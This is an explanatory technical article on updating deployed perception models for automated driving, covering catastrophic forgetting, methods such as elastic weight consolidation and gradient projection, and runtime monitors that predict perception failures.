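# Continual learning models that flag their own likely failures, and what they forget when updated

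## What it means to update a deployed perception model

A perception model turns an automated system's raw sensor data into a description of what kinds of objects are nearby and where they are. In an automated car, the software that plans and steers uses this description. Engineers mostly build perception models from deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by training on examples. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that the training data are unlikely to cover every case the car will meet. Developers therefore continue training after release. The deployed model is the version in service, and an update is any further training that changes its behaviour.

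Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector for a car's front camera on clear-weather footage, by day and by night, and releases it. In winter the detector misses people in the snow, so the developer retrains it on a few weeks of snow footage, mostly shot in daylight. The developer then needs to check whether the new version still detects pedestrians on clear nights, as the old one did, and whether its monitor, the component that warns of likely misses, still raises an alarm when the detector is about to fail.

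A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. A detector that has become slightly worse at night, paired with a monitor that catches the extra misses, might be safer on the road than a better detector with a monitor that no longer matches it. For both questions, the update should be compared with the deployed model rather than a weaker laboratory baseline, because the developer has to choose between keeping the deployed model in service and replacing it.

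### New conditions and new classes

The obvious way to avoid problems when updating a model is to retrain it on all the footage, old and new. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry tend to do this, periodically retraining the whole network from scratch even though it takes a lot of computation. Training only on the new data does not work, because the network adapts too strongly to them. Continuing to train from the existing weights often gives unsatisfactory results too, even when the old and new data are used together.

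Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in stages, with little or no access to the earlier data. When it snows, the conditions change but the detector's task is still to find pedestrians. Researchers call this domain-incremental learning, and van de Ven and colleagues illustrate it with driving in various weather conditions. In class-incremental learning, the model must learn to recognize additional classes. *DIRA* (2022), a paper on adapting models to new conditions from few samples, gives the example of a digit reader that already handles 0 to 9 and must add "10" as a class. For the car, the equivalent would be an update that adds electric scooter riders as a separate category.

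When an update adds new classes, the model has to distinguish things that never appeared together in training, such as scooter riders from one batch and pedestrians from another. New conditions don't create this problem, but camera images come with no label such as "snow" or "clear night", so a developer who keeps one network per type of weather must also build something that picks the right one.

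Real weather also changes less neatly than the conditions in most experiments. Van de Ven and colleagues describe the common set-up as a series of distinct tasks, often with marked boundaries. Some methods rely on those boundaries, for instance to decide when to store a copy of the model. But winter arrives gradually, through sleet and slush, and returns the next year. For many methods, it is unclear how they could benefit from encountering a condition again.

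### How the forgetting problem came to light

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. Researchers expected some loss from the start, but Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that it might be mild, because the many small weight changes made for the new task could largely cancel out in their effect on the old one.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network can quickly forget what it has learned when it is trained on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, describes their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five passes of the new training, its accuracy on the ones facts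 fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of them correctly. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list fairly gradually, and this contrast prompted McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's forgetting "catastrophic".

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another, as subjects do in memory experiments. He also found that, as learning went on, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or fluctuated, a problem that has received less attention. He tried several variants, including a network with prior learning, but none solved these problems. Some monitors work by telling old inputs from new ones, so the result is an early hint that sequential training can disturb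 the warning signal as well as the skill, though Ratcliff was modelling human memory rather than a deployed system.

How much old knowledge a network loses depends partly on how one measures the loss. The first studies counted a pattern as forgotten if the network's output strayed too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, and often found that it recovered very quickly. French adds that later work showed some forgetting is harder to reverse. Even if a car's detector could regain its ability to detect pedestrians at night after a little retraining, it would still miss them until someone retrained it.

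The network forgets because it stores everything in one shared set of weights, so training for snow changes weights that night detection depends on. This sharing is also what lets the network generalise from its examples. Lack of capacity is not the cause, since Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the same network can learn both tasks if training interleaves them. Two groups showed in 2013 that larger modern networks have the same problem.

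A developer could prevent all forgetting by freezing every weight, which would preserve the model's performance at night but also keep it from improving in snow. A system has to take in new information without damaging what it has already learned, and measures that help with one often hurt the other. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off. Long sequences of updates can also reduce plasticity, leaving a network substantially less able to learn anything new.

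Van de Ven and colleagues sort the proposed remedies into six groups, four of which cover most of what follows:

- Replay mixes stored examples from earlier stages, here clear-night images, into training on the new data.
- Penalties on weight change discourage training from moving the weights that seem to matter most for earlier data. Estimating which weights those are is hard.
- Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs on a chosen set of images.
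- Separate parameters for new data reserve or add part of the network for snow and leave the rest alone. Unless someone states the weather, the system then needs a way to recognise it.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor scores each input or prediction for risk of failure and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It has to work without correct labels to check against, because nobody labels the images while the car is moving. As an example of a perception failure, Yatbaz and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber vehicle failed to correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, who died. They list night-time and bad weather among the conditions that can cause perception errors. After an alarm, a vehicle at automation Level 3, which has a human driver standing by, can hand over control. A Level 4 vehicle, which does not count on a driver, can carry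 out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

That definition leaves "failure" open, and monitors differ in what they watch for. Some look for inputs unlike the training data, which is called novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a robot by Richter and Roy that compares each camera image with its training data and switches to cautious behaviour when the two differ too much. The robot had fewer collisions than the baseline and reached its goals faster.

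Other monitors detect doubtful predictions, regardless of what the input looks like. One system in the same survey uses a traffic-sign detector's internal signals to find traffic signs that the detector has probably missed. A monitor may also try to predict a failure of the whole system. Daftry and colleagues trained one on a small drone's camera images and the apparent motion between frames to predict when the drone would fail to navigate safely.

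In the snow example, one of these targets can occur without another within a minute of driving. The first flakes make the image unfamiliar, but the detector may still be coping. The detector may miss a pedestrian on a far pavement, which is a wrong prediction, but the car would have passed at a safe distance anyway. The planner's own errors can also cause difficulty when every detection is right.

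*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can classify unfamiliar images correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. The network it tests sorts small photographs into ten classes. It correctly labels a picture of a cat brightened to four times the normal level, which is plainly unlike the training images, although it gets only 37.9% of test images right at that brightness. But it misclassifies an unaltered picture of a frog from the ordinary test set. It even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

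Which images count as unfamiliar is a matter of judgement. At twice the normal brightness, the network's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a novelty detector that rejected all of those images would reject many that the network handles correctly.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a flawless novelty detector by using the true labels, familiar or unfamiliar, and counted how many of the network's errors it would have caught. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse when they were altered versions of ordinary images. The missed errors occur on familiar images, so better novelty detection cannot catch them. Their exact share depends on the mix of images in the test. Every image of a new kind of object counts as an error, so if such images were rarer, errors on familiar images would make up more of the total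 and the detector would miss a larger share.

### Why the right monitor changes with the model

The alternative standard in the same paper is simple to state. Write f for the model, x for an input and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor outputs 0 (accept) for every input in the model's scope, meaning the inputs the model gets right, and 1 (reject) for every other input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, uses the same standard. The scope includes inputs that look unlike the training data if the model gets them right, and excludes familiar-looking inputs that it gets wrong. A failure-prone input here is one the model is likely to get wrong.

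Because the scope is defined for one particular model, an update that changes the weights to produce a second model f′ will probably change both the scope and the perfect monitor. Suppose the snow training has made the detector better in snow but worse at night. A monitor fitted to the old version may now warn too often in snow and miss failures at night. A novelty detector fitted afresh to all the footage may do no better at night, because clear nights were in the training data all along and still look familiar, even though the updated model handles them less well.

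A false alarm is an alarm raised when the system was coping, and a missed failure is a failure that the monitor didn't flag beforehand. Guérin and colleagues connect false alarms with availability, the readiness of a system to deliver correct service, and missed failures with safety. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. If the threshold is low enough, the monitor misses nothing, but the car keeps handing back control or pulling over. Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. An alarm about the undetected pedestrian on the far pavement is correct for a monitor of predictions but false for a monitor of whole-system failures, so error rates from the two kinds of monitor are not directly comparable.

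### Why a better average can hide a worse detector

Developers usually judge an update by average accuracy on a test set, but the average can rise while performance on a rare, dangerous case gets worse. Every test image counts equally, so if the set contains many snow scenes and very few people in dark clothing on unlit roads, a modest gain on the first group outweighs a severe loss on the second. The average also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is, so missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead counts the same as a harmless error.

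Giving each condition equal weight only partly helps. In an extreme example from Van de Ven and colleagues, a model that has forgotten everything old scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second. Its average is the same as that of a model that has learned nothing new and scores the reverse. Researchers distinguish the two by reporting backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. In the running example, this would mean scoring clear nights separately, before and after the snow update.

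Scoring a model separately for each condition works only for the conditions somebody thought to separate. Within "clear night", an update may improve results on lit high streets and worsen them at unlit crossings, and the night score can still go up. Similarly, a monitor's overall detection rate can hold steady or rise when it catches more failures in snow but fewer at those crossings. Finer groups help until they contain too few images for a reliable score. Another approach is to run both versions on the same images and look for negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

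## Theory: why training on new data erases old behaviour

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the correct ones on some set of data. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the slope of the loss as that weight increases. In the snow update, each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the loss on snow footage, without taking clear nights into account. The effect on night detection depends on how the direction of this gradient compares with that of the gradient of the loss on clear-night footage.

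### One training step

Write g_old for the gradient of the loss on the old footage, g_new for the gradient on the snow footage, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The step changes the weights by −η g_new. For a short step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, so

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on snow also helps at night, but if it is negative, the old loss rises, which researchers call gradient interference. *FOGO* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm meant to reduce forgetting, treats ordinary training and continual learning as having the same interference problem, except that the conflicting gradients come from different sources and occur at different rates.

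For example, a model with only two weights might have an old gradient of (1, 0), a new gradient of (−0.8, 0.6) and a learning rate of 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −0.8, so a step that uses only the new gradient raises the old loss by 0.08 and lowers the new loss by 0.1. A step that uses the sum of the two gradients, (0.2, 0.6), lowers both losses by 0.02. Replay helps in the same way, because stored night images put the old gradient back into the step, although the model then learns snow more slowly.

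### Curvature near an old optimum

A deployed model has usually finished training on its old data, so its weights sit near a point where the old loss is lowest and g_old is close to zero. The formula above then predicts almost no forgetting. The cost comes from the next term in the approximation, which involves curvature, the rate at which the slope grows as a weight moves away from its best value. If each weight i has curvature h_i and moves by Δ_i,

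change in old loss ≈ ½ Σ h_i Δ_i²

With curvatures of 100 and 1, moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss on the old data by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. Forgetting therefore depends on whether the new training moves the weights in directions of high curvature. Few directions in a trained network have high curvature, so a random move would mostly avoid them.

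In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of an update from new training lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss rises most steeply. Random changes to the weights caused almost no forgetting. The first-order formula explained little of the measured forgetting and sometimes predicted that the old loss would fall, whereas the curvature term tracked the early rise in that loss.

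Similar data cannot fully explain this alignment, which appeared even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights. After training on the old task, the network's layers pass signals mainly along a few directions. The old curvature and the new gradient both depend on those layers, so they tend to lie in the same small part of the weight space. The proof covers simplified networks without the usual non-linear steps between layers. In these networks the effect needs at least two layers, so theory based on single-layer models may understate the problem.

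### Elastic weight consolidation

If steep directions are the expensive ones, a developer can charge the training process for moving along them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived such a charge from probability theory. They treat training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the old data A and the new data B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

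log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the new loss, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything the old data contribute is in the middle term, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on the old weights θ*, narrow for weights that the old data pin down and wide for the rest. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so training now minimises

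L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

This method is called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The number λ sets how much the old task counts, and F_i is the Fisher information of weight i. F_i is the squared derivative of the log-probability of an output with respect to weight i, averaged over the old inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. It is large when a small change in the weight alters the predictions a lot. Near a minimum, it matches the curvature of the loss, but computing it takes only first derivatives. For two weights with F values of 100 and 1, and with λ set to 1, the penalties for a move of 0.1 are 0.5 and 0.005, as before. The developer has to keep the old weights and the F values but none of the old images.

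EWC's quadratic approximation is accurate only near the old weights, and a long update may move far from them. EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately, ignoring how weights act together. Suppose the old loss has curvature 100 when two weights rise together and 1 when one rises as the other falls. Raising both by 0.1 increases the old loss by 1.0, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it by 0.01. EWC uses a curvature of 50.5 for each weight, so its penalty is 0.505 for either move, about half the real increase in the first case and fifty times the real increase in the second. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes keeping a single dominant direction instead, for image generators in which finding that direction takes little computation.

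The original paper was vague about how to calculate F. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that popular software libraries add up the gradients of a batch of images before squaring them. Gradients of +1 and −1 from two images then cancel to zero, although each shows that the weight matters. On a simple digit benchmark, this shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did, so a λ copied from another paper may give far too little protection.

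Even with exact F values, the penalty would only discourage a harmful change, not prevent it. If the new loss has slope s along a weight, training settles where the slope and the penalty balance, at s/(λF) from the weight's old value. With F at 100 and λ at 1, a slope of 10 moves the weight by 0.1 and raises the old task's loss by 0.5. A slope of 100 moves it by 1 and, if the quadratic still holds, raises the loss by 50. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) raise this objection in *SafeAdapt* for agents that learn from rewards, where a strong enough reward can override the penalty and degrade safety without limit.

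### Gradient projection

Another way to protect the old task is to leave the loss alone and change the step. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) removes from each new gradient the part that points along stored old gradients:

g̃ = g_new − Σ_k (g_new · v_k) v_k

Here the v_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the old gradients. In the two-weight example, the only such direction is (1, 0), and the projected gradient is (0, 0.6). The old loss no longer changes to first order, and the new loss falls by 0.036 rather than 0.1.

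The method stores the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples, which generally do not vanish at an old optimum. The gradient of the old loss is close to zero there, so storing it would protect very little. The output gradients also capture the loss's curvature. When a model fits its old data well, the loss rises steeply almost only in directions that change its outputs on that data, so a small step perpendicular to all the stored gradients barely changes the loss. EWC penalises movement in the steep directions, whereas projection removes it. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) brings the two approaches closer by using the Fisher information to define "perpendicular", which measures steps by their effect on predictions rather than by the raw distance between weights.

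The stored gradients describe the old weights, and recomputing them as the weights change would require the old data. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that each new task has a smaller space to learn in, that the old tasks cannot improve, and that projection struggles or breaks down when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Updating on snowy footage is probably such a case, since snowy and clear footage show much the same roads, vehicles and people. According to Peng and colleagues, the usual implementations deal with the alignment that arises as signals pass forward through the layers, but not the alignment that arises as gradients pass back. They reduced forgetting further by adding a second projection for the backward part.

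### What an adaptive optimiser does to the protection

All of this assumes that the weights move exactly along the gradient the method supplies, but they do not under Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and moves the weight by −η m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives relatively larger steps to weights whose gradients have been small.

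Adam divides each weight's update by √v, which can turn the step back towards the protected direction. For example, if the old gradient is (1, 1), a projected new gradient of (1, −1) is perpendicular to it. If √v is 1 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, Adam's step follows (1, −2), and at a learning rate of 0.1 the old loss rises by 0.1. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports catastrophic forgetting from this cause in agents that learned three games in sequence. To remedy this, it projects Adam's output instead of its input.

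Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, describe a second problem, with the size of the step. Many methods multiply the gradient in a protected direction by 1 − α instead of removing it. But Adam divides the gradient by √v, which shrinks by the same factor, so the reduction cancels out. With α at 0.5, the gradient halves and the multiplier applied to it doubles. They measured a 2.14-fold increase in the multiplier, where their formula predicted a 2-fold increase. The formula applies to one direction in isolation and is exact only if that direction coincides with a single weight.

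In practice, ordinary projection still gave some protection. A language model trained on eight text domains in turn scored 12.6 on a measure of forgetting without any protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 when v received the unmodified gradient. On a sequence whose domains overlapped more, this repair did worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2), but also making its strength depend on the overlap lowered the score to 9.4. These experiments used language models, so a developer would have to measure the size of the effect in a camera-based detector.

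### Certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, limit the weights directly. They calculate an interval for each weight such that any model whose weights all lie within their intervals keeps a required average performance on the old data. During the update, the developer clips any weight that leaves its interval. The guarantee therefore holds for any optimiser and any training data, including deliberately harmful data.

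To check a box, they pass the intervals through the network. A weight between 0.9 and 1.1 applied to an input of 2 gives an output between 1.8 and 2.2, and that range becomes the input to the next layer. The ranges contain every possible output but can be wider than necessary, and they widen with every layer. In a deep network, the permitted intervals for the early layers can become so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen. For their photograph benchmark, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the whole network on the first task and afterwards updated only its last layer. That could seriously restrict a detector in snow, if its early layers are the ones that need to adapt.

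The old data are also only a sample of the old distribution. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy on the whole distribution meets a target, the accuracy measured on N independent test images must exceed that target by √(ln 20/(2N)). With 1,000 images, the margin is 3.9 percentage points.

### When a first-order model can bound forgetting

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) ask how likely an unmodified update is to erase a particular fact when the training examples are randomly ordered. They fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and followed 64 protected facts for each combination of model, data source, learning rate and random seed. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten if its margin is below zero at any check during the run,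 which lasted 40 steps, or 80 in one study.

Researchers built a first-order model by nudging the weights slightly, repeating the same training and recording how each margin changed. The model predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest network, losing a fact takes a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one at which the predictions had been validated. More precise local measurements would not make the predictions reliable at that distance. The researchers prove that two smooth systems can agree throughout a region, in their values and in their derivatives up to any chosen order, and still differ by any chosen amount in the probability of a later event.

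Local measurements can nevertheless limit the probability that a margin first falls to a line just above zero. Let a be the distance between that line and the lowest margin in a reference run, V the variance that the training noise adds, and c the largest effect of a single step. R limits how far the margin could shift because the first-order model's own coefficients change during the run. If a is greater than R,

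probability of crossing ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

For example, with a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the probability is at most 1.5% when R is 0.2 and at most 47% when R is 0.7. There is no bound once R reaches 1.

The theorem applies to a linear approximation of the margin. It requires a cap on the effect of each step, which the paper enforces by clipping large gradients, and a V no smaller than the true variance. Applying the theorem to the real network would also require a limit on the gap between the approximation and the actual margin, which the paper has not verified. The experiments used plain gradient steps and LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Under Adam, the responses to the nudges stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps. It remains open whether the result holds under Adam or when all weights are retrained,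 and a developer might well retrain a detector under those conditions.

On real models, the bound held for every fact it covered, but it left many facts uncovered. A simplified version with R set to zero covered 81% of the facts that survived the reference run, but it failed in 14 of 112 conditions. All 34 facts on which it failed had an R at least as large as a. The complete bound excludes such facts and covered only 23.8%, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 pairings of a fact with a test run. Most of the excluded facts also survived.

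Su and Zhang noticed where the failures occurred only after seeing part of the data. They then preregistered tests on 43 further conditions. The complete bound held in all of them, and the simplified one failed on just 3 facts. R was again at least equal to a for these facts, but three cases are thin confirmation. The measurements also take as much computation as 38 test runs for a 40-step update and 68 for an 80-step one, whereas 59 test runs without a loss give comparable assurance about a fact. The bound is most useful when many people will run the same update from the same starting model. A developer who trains one new detector and sends it to every car can test the finished detector instead.

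### Forgetting without a drop in accuracy

Su and Zhang count a fact as lost when the model's answer becomes wrong. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting by how a model's predictions would change if it trained on data generated from those predictions, whether or not they are right. Such data contain nothing new to the model, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they change, the update has lost information, and the size of the change is the model's propensity to forget.

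Someone who considers every bias of a coin equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule raises this to 2/3 after a head and lowers it to 1/3 after a tail, so the average is still 1/2. Now take a learner that gives heads a probability of 0.8 but, after each flip, becomes certain that the same result will always follow. Before any flip, it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.64. After one flip generated from its own beliefs, that probability is 0.8 on average, because the learner has thrown away its earlier estimate.

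Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating has zero propensity to forget, even though it changes the model's parameters. EWC's derivation starts from this exact rule, but the approximations that follow can lose information. In a small regression example, they show that a learner restricted to a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent violates the consistency condition.

In experiments that varied the optimiser's momentum and the size of a small network, training loss fell fastest at an intermediate level of forgetting. Too little forgetting slowed adaptation, and too much made learning unstable. Some loss of information may therefore be useful to an approximate learner. This measure of efficiency covers only training loss, so a developer cannot use it to find out whether the lost information concerned, for example, pedestrians at night.

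Their definition does capture a change that affects a monitor. Suppose the updated detector still finds a pedestrian, but its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Accuracy on that image is unchanged, but a monitor that raises an alarm when confidence is below 0.7 would now raise a false one.

### Rare groups and missing conditions

A guarantee about average loss can hide harm to a small group, just as average accuracy can. Suppose images of people at unlit crossings make up 1% of the old data and have a gradient of (0.99, 0), while the other 99% have a gradient of (−0.01, 0). The average gradient is zero, so the model looks as if it has reached its optimum. If the model then takes the snow step from the beginning, with gradient (−0.8, 0.6) and learning rate 0.1, the loss at unlit crossings rises by about 0.08 to first order. The loss on the other images falls by 0.0008, and the average does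 not change.

Certifying the group separately would need enough images of it. With 20 independent images, the sampling margin given earlier grows to 27 percentage points, so even a perfect score supports a claim of only 73% accuracy. Bounds on single facts are similarly hard to extend to a set of facts, because their individual limits must be added up. For 64 facts at 5% each, the total is 320%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

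Anisimov and colleagues list every situation in which some action is unsafe, find a region of weights in which the agent chooses a safe action in all of them, and keep the update inside that region. The updated agent therefore acts safely in every listed situation, not just on average. The list is short because their agents move around small grids, one of them a frozen lake with holes in the ice, but nobody can list every image in which a detector might miss a person.

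The guarantees also don't cover conditions that are missing from the reference data. The deployed detector may work on foggy nights even though its developer never collected footage of them, because what it learned from clear nights happens to apply in fog too. An update could destroy that ability while every certified figure for clear nights still holds, and the developer would need images of foggy nights to detect the loss.

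## Recorded drives and simulator tests: monitors that learn from failures

A developer cannot collect images of every condition in advance, but can record failures as they occur and train a monitor on them. The monitor learns which inputs a particular model tends to fail on, including familiar-looking inputs that a novelty detector would not flag.

### Monitors trained once on recorded failures

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built a monitor of this kind for a small drone that flew through dense forest. The drone estimated depth from a single forward camera, and its planner used the resulting map to judge which of 78 candidate five-metre paths were clear of obstacles. To find out when those judgements were wrong, the researchers added a stereo camera and treated its depth map as the truth. They scored each image by the share of the 78 paths that the single-camera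 system judged correctly, so 60 correct paths would give a score of 0.77.

A separate network then learned to predict when the perception system would do badly, using the raw images and the apparent motion between them. It does not use the perception system's output, so it can raise an alarm before that system finishes processing the image.

To test the monitor, the researchers ranked images by predicted reliability, discarded the least reliable ones and measured the depth error on the rest. This lowered the error more than discarding images by the depth estimator's own uncertainty did. They found the same with two other depth estimators. One of these had a high average error, and discarding images by its own uncertainty worked little better than discarding them at random.

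In flight, a risk score above 0.5 triggered three seconds of evasive movement to give the camera a different view. The drone then flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. The researchers designed the movements by hand around known weaknesses, such as sudden rotation and overexposed images, so the flight result depends on the movements as well as the monitor.

The training scores apply to only one version of the perception system. If the developer updates the depth estimator, it will make errors on different images, and the monitor's training data will be out of date. The developer can fix this fairly easily by running the new version on the recorded flights, comparing its depth estimates with the stereo maps and retraining the monitor, all without flying the drone.

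Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to whole cars. The failures are disengagements, when a self-driving car returns control to the human safety driver, either because its own safety system requires it or because the driver steps in. Not every disengagement would have ended in a crash. Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. For successes, Kuhn randomly picked an equal number of ten-second sequences from uninterrupted driving, which brought the total to about 14 hours.

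Kuhn trained separate networks on the car's motion (speed, steering and acceleration), its planned path and its camera images. Their average accuracy was 78.8%, 79.6% and 85.1% respectively, and combining all three raised it to 89.1%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), a journal article on the same BMW data, averages the failure probabilities from the camera and motion networks. The camera network detects difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead, while the motion network responds to sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. Their combined prediction was more than 85% accurate seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. This warning is useful to an attentive driver, but Kuhn points out that someone who has not been watching the road can need up to half a minute to take over.

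Disengagement data are harder than depth labels to refresh after an update. A new depth estimator can process recorded images, but a disengagement depended on how the old software was driving, and the recording does not show whether the new software would have had the same trouble. Collecting another 2,549 examples would take months of supervised driving, or longer if the new version fails less often.

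### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the sequences in the BMW data end in a disengagement, but almost none do in ordinary driving. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 windows of driving precedes a failure, and that the monitor's detection rate equals its 85% accuracy. In 100,000 windows, it would catch 85 of the 100 that precede a failure, but it would also raise false alarms in 20% of the other 99,900, or 19,980 windows. Only 85 of its 20,065 alarms, about 0.4%, would be correct, compared with 81% in a test set with equal numbers of failures and successes.

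In a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of ordinary windows that pass without an alarm, so 85% accuracy and 20% false alarms imply a detection rate of 90%. The difference between accuracy and detection rate hardly changes the result, since even a monitor that caught every failure would be right in only 0.5% of its alarms at that false-alarm rate. Kuhn's three-input version, which caught over 86% of failures with a false-alarm rate below 15%, would be right in about 0.6%.

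The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be right at an 85% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.085%. If each window lasts ten seconds, a rate of 20% means 72 false alarms an hour, and few drivers would keep responding to them. This is a strong reason to keep training a monitor after release, when the car produces large amounts of data from ordinary driving.

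### An autoencoder as a monitor

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe SelfOracle, a monitor that needs no recorded failures. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on normal driving rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones poorly. The risk score is the reconstruction error,

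e(x) = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x′_i)²

where x_i and x′_i are the i-th of the N colour values in the original and the rebuilt image.

SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The developer chooses what share of normal frames may cause false alarms, and SelfOracle uses the fitted curve to find the error that only that share should exceed. For one curve in the paper, with an average error of 0.038, the threshold is about 0.056 if 5% of normal frames may cause alarms and about 0.065 if 1% may. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

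Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor in the Udacity simulator, an open-source program in which a neural network steers a car around a track. They ran 72 simulations, covering three driving networks on three tracks in eight combinations of weather and light. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the best autoencoder predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, and it raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but with the threshold set for 1%, the monitor predicted only 56% of failures.

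In the altered conditions, 28% of the alarms were correct at the 5% setting. Nearly 6% of the scored windows there preceded a failure, far more than on an ordinary road. If 1 window in 1,000 preceded a failure and the false-alarm rate were the same as in normal conditions, about 1.6% of alarms would be correct.

SelfOracle is a novelty detector, so it has the weakness that Guérin and colleagues measured. It can miss failures on familiar images and raise alarms on unfamiliar ones that the driving model handles well. It can also raise alarms on normal scenes that are rare in its training data. On a mostly straight track, for example, the autoencoder may reconstruct the few sharp bends badly even though the car takes them easily.

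### Retraining the monitor on its false alarms

Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, try to remove these false alarms by checking each alarm against how well the car is driving. They use one of two signals for this:

- Lateral deviation is the distance between the car and the centre of the road. The limit for good driving is 1.5 metres on two of the tracks and 0.5 metres on the third, where the road is narrow.
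- Dropout variance is a measure of the driving network's own uncertainty. The network processes the same image 128 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and the signal is the spread of the steering angles it produces.

The alarm threshold γ is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution fitted to the reconstruction errors. An error above γ counts as a likely true alarm if the car is driving badly and a likely false alarm if it is driving well. Images that trigger likely false alarms are used for retraining. Neither step needs a human label, because the autoencoder learns to reproduce the image itself.

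The driving network had no accidents on sunny laps, so every alarm there was false, and each signal correctly identified about nine in ten of them as false. Lateral deviation did worst on a track with long bends, where the car could stray from the ideal line without being in danger.

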